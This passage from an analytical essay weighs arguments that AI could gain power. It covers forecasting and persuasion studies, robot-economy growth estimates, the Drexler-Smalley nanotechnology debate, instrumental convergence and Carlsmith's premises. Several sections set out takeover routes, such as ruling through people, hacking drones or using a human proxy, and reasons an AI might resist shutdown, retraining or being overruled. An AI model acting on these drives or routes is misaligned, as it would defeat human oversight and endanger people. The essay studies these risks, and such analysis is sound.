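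An everyday version of this objection is that the cleverest people are rarely the most powerful. Heads of government, for example, are not usually the best mathematicians in their countries. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes the point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and answers that powerful people acquire as much intelligence as they can by hiring physicists. It argues that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. A person also needs courage and goals, whereas a computer needs no courage, will get goals from people, and can hire both humans and other AI systems.

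A further reply is that differences in intelligence among people are small next to differences between species. Height matters in basketball, but the tallest professionals are often not the best because all of them are tall. Similarly, we learn little from comparing a president with a physicist about a mind as far above the physicist as the physicist is above a chimpanzee. However, this reply applies only to an AI system far more intelligent than people. A system only as clever as the cleverest people would be within the human range, where the most intelligent are often not the most powerful. It would also lack the things that put most leaders in office, such as votes, family connections and the legal right to hold the job.

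Narayanan and Kapoor also find the usual conception of "superintelligence" incoherent. Writers on the subject often show mice, chimpanzees, humans and AI as points along one line, but intelligence is not well defined, and nobody can measure it across species on a single scale. This is a good reason to distrust the diagram but not to reject the idea. Superintelligence can be defined without a single scale, because a system that is better than another at almost everything is ahead of it however one weights the different skills. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that a person is smarter than a mouse, however many dimensions intelligence has.

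Their next argument is that AI should be compared with a person using AI, and that it is not more intelligent than that pair in any useful sense. The reply is that this is true almost by construction, since any improvement in the AI also improves the pair. It can be true even when the person contributes nothing, as chess illustrates. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a human and a computer play as a team, and for years such teams beat computers playing alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human had become useless by about 2013. A more serious problem is that the pair exists only while the AI is on the person's side, which the argument for catastrophe puts in doubt. If an AI turned on people, they might still have other AI systems to help them against it.

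Both sides can accept that intelligence and culture worked together in early humans, and that AI systems start with a great deal of culture. They disagree about how much additional power more intelligence brings in a world already full of culture. A superintelligence might be only slightly more effective than a well-run human organisation if the easy gains have gone and luck decides most of what remains, but it could be far more effective if people have been missing most of what a better mind would see.

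Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains to be small for many important tasks. They accept that machines far outperform people in areas like chess, where human slowness is a handicap. But in many other areas, they think that there is a high "irreducible error", which no amount of intelligence would remove because the events themselves are partly random, and that human performance is already close to that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

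Human performance is not always a good guide to the best performance possible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that people were stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. But forecasting and persuasion are better tests for the present question, because they depend on other people's behaviour and are skills that anyone seeking power would want.

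### The forecasting test

Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that the best models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

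AI systems may have caught up with superforecasters a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Those questions often concern one-off events, so past frequencies are less helpful.

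Two objections reduce the weight of this result. First, the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would have done since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving machines with humans as they were in 2024, and the institute agrees that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. Second, forecasters on market questions receive the current market price, so a system can do well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 human and machine forecasters on record by 11 August and found that none had beaten the price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

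The website Metaculus avoids the frozen snapshot by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. It combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean equal accuracy (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

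| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals until the middle of 2025, then almost closed the gap in under a year. Metaculus found that nine of the ten professionals had individually beaten every bot in the spring, but only four did by the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his earlier judgment that language models could not compete with the best humans. In November, Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional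 questions. They have been tested less on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A system planning to take power would need to answer many such questions.

The prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has held so far, since AI has only caught up with them. We would see much the same result whether AI had reached its limit or was on its way to surpassing people. In July, Alexander called the prediction "a great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) and expected a decisive answer within two years.

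In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander considers how much better than the best humans AI could become at forecasting. He discusses a 2010 study of sports results and film takings, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6%. Reeves takes this as a sign that little predictability was left to find. Alexander replies that sport is an unusually hard case because leagues work hard to match teams evenly. By comparing AI with earlier advances in forecasting and chess, he makes three rough estimates of how good the best possible AI might be. If a market gave a 50% chance to something that was in fact going to happen, the AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. Alexander puts about 70% on AI ending up far beyond top humans, but by these estimates even that AI would be far from predicting the future with certainty.

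### The persuasion test

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the sceptics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with either an AI model or a human who tried to change their minds. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching based on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. None of the 275 human persuaders assessed individually in the first two studies had an estimated effect larger than the AI's.

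The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote more, and faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

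Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower: it was about getting people to act against their own interests. The nearest test is an experiment in which people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues hired canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for this charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving a few pence to charity is barely against one's interests, and the experiment did not test whether people would hand over their savings or a password. The effects on opinion also faded. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 at a follow-up typically ten months later, when the humans' effect was too small to detect.

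The prediction therefore still holds in its strict form, but the reason for it looks weaker, because trained humans were not near the limit of persuasion by text. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the AI won through speed, which they had already listed as a human weakness, and that word for word it was no better than a good debater. This hardly matters for power, since a system that wins people over with a flood of claims has still won them over, and unlike a canvasser it can talk to thousands of people at once. Access might limit it, though. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes with people who had agreed to take part, and outside a paid study an AI might never get that much of anyone's attention.

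### What a small advantage is worth

Even if AI never gets far beyond people at any one task, small advantages can add up when a machine uses them often. Suppose a bettor finds events that have a 54% chance of happening but that the market prices at 50%, and stakes 8% of their money on each at even odds. Their money then grows by an average of 0.54 × ln(1.08) + 0.46 × ln(0.92), or about 0.32%, per bet. After a thousand independent bets, the typical result is about 25 times the starting sum.

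Something like this has already happened. One founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He said it couldn't do this again, because it had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest. Here, intelligence could be turned into money until too few bad bets were left to exploit. No one knows whether the wider economy would run out of opportunities as quickly, but it is vastly larger than Kalshi.

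AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes a rapid takeover, through very powerful technology or scheming, from a gradual one, in which AI systems gain more power and resources than people do on average. The argument from culture weakens the rapid version much more than the gradual one. One mind can't quickly replace what whole societies have built up, but in a gradual takeover AI systems would work inside those societies and use their banks, courts and companies.

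The AI's winnings on Kalshi went to the company that ran it, because the law allows companies, but not software, to own money. This is the gap between capability and power that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and it exists because human institutions maintain it. A superintelligence would have to find a way around it, perhaps by working through a person willing to accept money on its behalf.

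## How quickly new designs could become working machines

Even with money and a person willing to spend it on its behalf, a superintelligence would have to wait while factories turned its designs into machines. People might not notice in time to react if the wait were a few weeks, but 30 years would give them many chances to step in.

Few people have tried to estimate how long it would take to turn new designs into working machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that researchers have thought a lot about how good AI might get but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a huge population of superhuman AI agents to develop something like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. That could happen only if the main obstacle today is a shortage of very good workers, and almost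 nobody has checked whether it is.

Epoch AI proposes that researchers pick one technology, state how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then estimate how long the job would take. This gives a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, which is useful because nobody knows what one would be like. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build something in three years, a billion smarter ones could too. This kind of reasoning has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples from the successes. Building the technology can also take a long time, and no rocket reached space until 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation.

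### From human workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages that might follow once AI can do the mental work of running an economy. They call the note rough and say they are not confident in its numbers.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear camera phones so that it can see their work and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold without any new robots. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better management would make firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. The productivity figures come from comparing average workers and firms with the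 best ones, and assume that AI could bring everyone up to the top standard.

Tenfold is probably too high. Some of the best firms are productive because they have the best workers, so the estimate partly double-counts that advantage. Bricklayers also can't lay ten times as many bricks unless brickworks make ten times as many. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, allows for a much smaller gain in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He reports that a factory near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one, and assumes AI could close about a third of that gap.

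In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories make more robot factories. The factories together would make everything they needed, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Their first method starts from US manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment they owned. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and superhuman management might cut this to one year. Their second method imagines a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but nobody can build factories that fast, so they raise the figure to between one and two years, then lower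 it again because AI would replace paid engineers. The estimate is loose, and an appendix to their note gives "a few years" instead.

Growth would then speed up, because products usually get cheaper as factories make more of them. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the number of robots doubles once a year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. If nothing ran short, any number of further doublings would fit within six years of the start.

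Davidson and Hadshar's third stage describes how fast growth could get before something ran short, as it eventually would. In this stage, very small machines (nanotechnology) build things, since small things are quicker to make. Davidson and Hadshar base their speed limit on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they conclude that machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals show that something with a brain and a body can multiply this fast, but a fruit fly eats food that other organisms have already made, while a machine would have to mine and refine its own metal. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence on their own.

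### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder's estimates have a firmer basis because he starts from records of what factories use. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) draws on US government input-output tables, which show what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and on companion tables of how much equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief invented the input-output method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting an economy much like the one he had measured, and an economy run by robots would be very different.

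The calculation asks how fast the economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. Let x be a list of how much each industry produces in a year. For each dollar of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it must own. If every industry grows at the same rate g, output has to cover all three needs:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

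The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate, g, that any mix of industries can sustain. Suppose the only industry is a machine shop that owns $1 million of machines and makes $700,000 of new ones a year, of which $90,000 replace worn-out ones. Its stock grows at a rate of 0.61 a year, so it doubles in ln 2 / 0.61, or about 1.1 years. Binder gets the same doubling time for the whole US economy if labour were free and factories kept their present working hours.

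The real economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and there would be no one to staff the extra factories. Robots would solve the staffing problem. The table shows the doubling times implied by the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* as Binder adds each cost in turn.

| Cost added | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
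|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Harder mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| A share of output for people to consume | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy production, his best single measure of the economy's size, would take roughly four years to double and about two more to double again.

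All this assumes today's production methods. If factories can choose among methods people have already used, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Some of the best methods are old. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern mill but less machinery per ton, which is an advantage when robots make labour cheap and machinery limits growth.

Binder's calculation also assumes that robots can do every job the growing economy needs. If they can't, the jobs left to people could limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if US businesses had automated no new kinds of task after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow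 20-fold before workers ran short. This argument works better for a task like packing boxes than for one that takes ten years to learn.

Computer chips are another possible bottleneck. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought advanced chip factories could plausibly delay everything else because they are very complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs, so it could start building more chip factories earlier. The question remains unsettled, and Binder said he had not studied chips in detail.

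His figures are best read as estimates of what would be physically possible after full automation. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis gives very little information about how likely such growth is. Governments might forbid it, for example. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because any country that broke it would become vastly richer within a few years.

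### The time a solar panel takes to repay its energy

Better technology could shorten these doubling times, but energy limits how far. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. A field of such panels that used all its power to make more panels could grow by at most 10% a day, which means doubling in about a week. If the whole economy runs on those panels, it can't keep doubling faster than that, however intelligent the AI in charge.

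Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mostly because manufacturers design them to survive for decades outdoors. An economy that doubled every few weeks would not need such durability, because the panels built at any one time would soon be a tiny fraction of the total. Binder has designed a system around a thin plastic film that lasts one year, with batteries and power lines to match. Epoch AI reports his finding that the system could double on a timescale of weeks. Epoch AI could think of no other public example of someone working out a technology's engineering from explicit assumptions about future AI.

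The design shows that energy need not limit growth to one doubling a year, but not that everything else could grow as fast. The film depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and robots and chips need much longer supply chains than plastic film does.

### Counting robots

Even fast growth in robot production would start from a small base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. For an AI system to get a billion a year, production would have to double 16 times, since 16,000 × 2^16 is about 1.05 billion. That would take until 2041 if production doubled every year, or until 2033 if it doubled every six months.

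Humanoid robot output has recently doubled every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't expect that pace to be a reliable guide to future growth. Output is easier to double when it is small, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work. Parts would also run short. Each robot needs dozens of reducers, which are gears that turn a motor's speed into enough force to lift a limb. If all the suitable reducers the world now makes went into humanoids, they would supply about 500,000 robots a year, only five doublings above the 2025 level.

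Manufacturers can make more reducers by building new factories, which takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Even in the Second World War, with massive government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoid robots became enormous at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. They assume human managers and don't count on robots building other robots, so a superintelligence might do better.

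It might also need far fewer than a billion robots. In Binder's model, the economy has tens of millions of robots within a few years, and making them takes only about 1% of its output. Power generation takes longer to expand, so it may be a better guide than the number of humanoids to how soon an AI-run economy could outgrow ours.

### Machines made of molecules

Working nanotechnology could make most of these figures irrelevant. Eric Drexler, who popularized the word in the 1980s, imagined "molecular assemblers" that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. He argued that parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so a factory made of them could produce a million times as much for its weight. It could also build copies of itself.

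The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought such assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a device for placing single atoms would need several tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler answered him in an open letter, which Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003) published with the letters that followed. He wrote that his assemblers had no fingers because they would move whole molecules into place, as enzymes do in living cells.

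Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing made this way could include steel, copper or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his factories would be dry and contain no enzymes, using conveyors and positioning arms under computer control. Smalley agreed that an arm could push two molecules together and cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that would work reliably to make "a very, very short list".

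Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because his proposals did not use them. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, because chemists already make metals and semiconductors without it. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse that claim. But Smalley's last point still stands, because nobody has shown that enough reactions would work to build a general-purpose factory, and nobody has built one. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome disease and poverty by the 2020s, which has not happened.

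This failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because humans never made the large, coordinated effort that Drexler thought the project would need. Bacteria also show that molecular machines can copy themselves within hours, at least in water. Still, the case for the capability claim is much weaker if it depends on dry nanotechnology than if robots and ordinary factories would be enough.

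### A discovery waiting for the laboratory

The route Drexler proposed in 2003 starts with molecules that assemble themselves in water, and it draws on protein research. AI is already speeding up part of that research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that agents running on its Claude models had found a new enzyme system. The agents had searched DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 950. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), they identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20.

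One candidate stood out because its gene lay beside an odd series of repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They also report that the repeats are highly active when the virus carrying them infects bacteria. An odd pattern of repeats was also the first sign of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

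Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. But Bassi reported that at the end of September the company's experts still did not know what the system was for. To find out, someone has to disable parts of it, grow the viruses in bacteria and see what changes, and a more intelligent experimenter would still have to wait just as long for the bacteria to grow.

Such a wait is normal. Scientists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they were part of an immune system until 2007. Much of that delay came from a lack of interest, which a million AI researchers would not share. But each round of experiments would still take time, and inventing new molecular machines would take many rounds. The robot economy in Binder's calculation would not have to wait for these experiments, because it uses only existing technology.

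### Who keeps the machines running

Until robots can do the work, an AI system depends on people to keep its hardware running. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and behind each of these stand mines, factories and repair crews. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* draws the consequence that an AI could kill everyone without robots, but would then stop working itself. To rule a world without people, it would first need machines that could run the whole supply chain. (How this dependence affects what an AI would choose to do is a separate matter from whether it could do without us.)

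The essay suggests that an AI secretly controlling one country might build these machines in about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. This looks too fast. Binder's model starts with the entire US economy and assumes robots that can already do every job, factories running day and night, and no construction delays, yet energy production still takes more than two years to double. The essay also says the robot infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. Other governments would probably notice construction on that scale and, as the essay says, might attack before it was complete.

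If an automated economy took ten years to double instead of one, an AI system would need people for decades and could not surprise them with an army it had built. A lead over rivals would also matter much less. A country or an AI system that is two years ahead has four times its rival's production if production doubles every year, but only about 15% more if it doubles every ten years.

None of this would stop an AI from ruling through people. The same essay points out that an AI could take power without killing anyone or building any robots, by controlling humans and making them do the physical work. Dictators already govern millions of people who could easily overpower them if they acted together. An AI in that position could direct workers, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, and use machines that already exist. Factories made about 16 million drones in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's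 count, and an AI that had hacked some of them could use them without waiting for more to be built.

Power that relies on people is less secure than power over machines, because people can turn against the AI. It would have to keep enough of them loyal, frightened or unaware of whom they were working for until its robots could replace them. If building those robots takes decades instead of years, people have more time to find out and act, so slow growth makes lasting control harder but not impossible.

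## The case that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

A superintelligence that could run its own robot factories might still have no reason to turn them against people. The main argument that it would have a reason applies even if nobody gave it a love of power or a hatred of humans. The argument's best-known early example is a chess-playing robot.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals, improve themselves and gather resources, unless their designers take specific steps to prevent this. He called these tendencies drives. For example, a chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that the robot would also break into other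 machines to copy itself, and would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, although some adults in his audiences had stood up and screamed at him. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, notes that the standard AI textbook now describes a chess machine that blackmails its opponent and hijacks extra computing power as a logical result of having winning as its only objective.

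Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it anyway, since not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He proposed the instrumental convergence thesis instead. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The more intelligent the agent, the more likely it is to notice that these things would help. (Critics dispute the step from "would help" to "will probably pursue".)

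### Five things that help with most goals

Survival is the simplest of the five instrumental goals that Bostrom lists. A system that still exists tomorrow can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own existence. This reasoning applies only to goals that extend into the future. A drone whose one goal is to deliver a parcel by noon has no such reason to survive after noon. Because software can copy itself, a program could also let someone destroy the computer it runs on if copies elsewhere would carry on the work.

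But copies with different goals would not carry on the work, so Bostrom considers keeping the same final goals even more basic than survival. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to burn them. While it still loves books, the agent would consider this change a disaster, so it has a reason to prevent it. An agent has the same reason to prevent its developers from retraining it, even if they have discovered that they gave it the wrong goals.

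An agent might sometimes have reason to change its goals, though. In an example Omohundro credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals see this, so that they would be afraid to attack. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, because others would then make deals with it. People sometimes change their goals on purpose too, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love it.

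Even a badly chosen goal can give an AI a reason to seek power. If the chess robot's goal is to make its internal count of wins as high as possible, it can raise the count directly and never play again. But it would still have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the count or switching the robot off.

Self-improvement is useful because a better design helps with every later task. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent it by denying a system access to its own code. A capable system would look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building a second system to do the thinking it could not do itself.

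He also thinks that self-improvement leads systems towards maximising expected utility, which means picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value by their own scale. His example of a flawed agent is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller always prefers another city to the current one, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. A system that examined its own design would have a reason to remove such flaws, and a theorem in economics implies that an agent without them acts as if it were maximising expected utility. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that systems would become more rational as they gained resources.

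Bostrom is more cautious about whether every agent would want to improve itself. A flaw in its reasoning may do an agent little harm if nobody is around to exploit it, and an agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. He compares such an agent to the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain. But he expects an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence to value self-improvement very highly.

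According to the instrumental convergence argument, better technology helps with almost any goal, so a superintelligence that could build powerful machines would have a reason to do so whether or not it had any interest in people. Bostrom defines better technology as more efficient ways of turning what an agent has into what it values, which includes faster algorithms as well as better factories. He thinks a superintelligence without serious rivals would probably want spacecraft that can copy themselves, and perhaps molecular nanotechnology, under an extremely wide range of possible goals.

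The strength of this reason depends on how much time and resources it would take to gain the power. Bostrom mentions that even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology that took more effort than it was worth. Estimates of how fast factories can grow are therefore evidence about whether a system would seek power, as well as whether it could. If a robot economy can double every year, a system with a large physical goal has a lot to gain from starting one. If Drexler's molecular factories would take 50 years of experiments, a system that must meet its goal by next month has no reason to start work on them.

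The last item is resources, which Omohundro lists as space, time, matter and energy. He warns that a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. People build up wealth partly for status, but Bostrom argues that even a machine with nobody to impress could have reason to seek more than a modest amount, because extra matter and energy could always go into more computers, backups or defences. Self-copying spacecraft would also let it gather resources with little effort, since one successful launch could eventually bring in the resources of many stars. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to plan better for that planet and to protect it.

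A small goal may not limit an agent's use for resources either. In Bostrom's example, an expected utility maximiser whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to keep checking that there are 32. Suppose it starts out 99.9% sure and each check halves the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.05 percentage points and the second by 0.025, and the gain never reaches zero. But the agent would soon stop if it also cared about something else that needed those resources. If it valued the resources for each check as much as a gain of 0.01 percentage points, it would stop after three checks. The example therefore depends on the agent caring only about paperclips.

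Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, imagined a system that took over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude have since proved it without taking over those resources. This is only weak evidence against the thesis, because Claude could not have taken over the Earth's computers and did not need them.

### Why people would be in the way

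None of the five goals refers to people. People would still be an obstacle, because they use land and energy that a system could use for something else and can interfere with its plans. Bostrom writes that a system that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with humans for years if that produced the most digits. But once it expected more digits from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Its good behaviour while it was weak would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do later.

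The threat of interference is much the same whatever the goal. If a system would succeed with a probability of 0.9 without interference, a 5% chance that people switch it off first lowers its chance of success to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. This proportional loss would be the same whether the goal was to calculate pi or clean rivers.

Clark argues that a system with the correctly specified goal of human welfare would still have an incentive to avoid interference. It would have no reason to kill anyone, but it could make the people in charge less likely to overrule it, perhaps by influencing them or becoming indispensable. He makes an exception for systems that value correction because they might be mistaken about their goals or how to achieve them. He also concedes that the argument shows that an incentive exists but not how strong it is, so it can't be used to predict what a system will do.

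### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put these ideas into an argument that a reader can assign probabilities to. Each of its six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.
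2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
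6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would be working against the people trying to contain it. Unlike Omohundro, he doesn't rely on the idea of an expected utility maximiser. His argument only requires a system that plans using a reasonably accurate picture of a world in which power is useful.

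Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains that the premises about difficulty (3) and harmful power-seeking (4) rest on the instrumental convergence thesis, but disputes that the thesis can support them. If power helped with only a few odd goals, developers could avoid those goals, and safe systems would be fairly easy to build. But if power helps with nearly every useful goal, a small mistake in a system's goals could give it a reason to take power from people.

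Instrumental convergence alone doesn't establish Carlsmith's third premise, however. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits the premise into the claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals and the claim that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. Only the second claim follows from the usefulness of power. Whether systems will have misaligned goals depends on how developers train them.

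The other premises need different support. The first two are about technology and business, and both look more likely to be true than they did in 2021, because companies now sell AI agents that plan and act for hours. Premise 5, full disempowerment, depends mainly on the capability claim, and premise 6, that this would be a catastrophe, is partly a value judgment.

Carlsmith put the probability of all six together at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in 2022. Because the probabilities multiply, doubts about instrumental convergence count twice. Someone who accepted the 5% figure in general, but thought premises 3 and 4 each half as likely as Carlsmith did, would end up at 1.25%. (A system's odds of success also affect whether it would act on its incentives, which is the subject of Carlsmith's later work and of results by the philosopher Christian Tarsney.)

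### Counting goals

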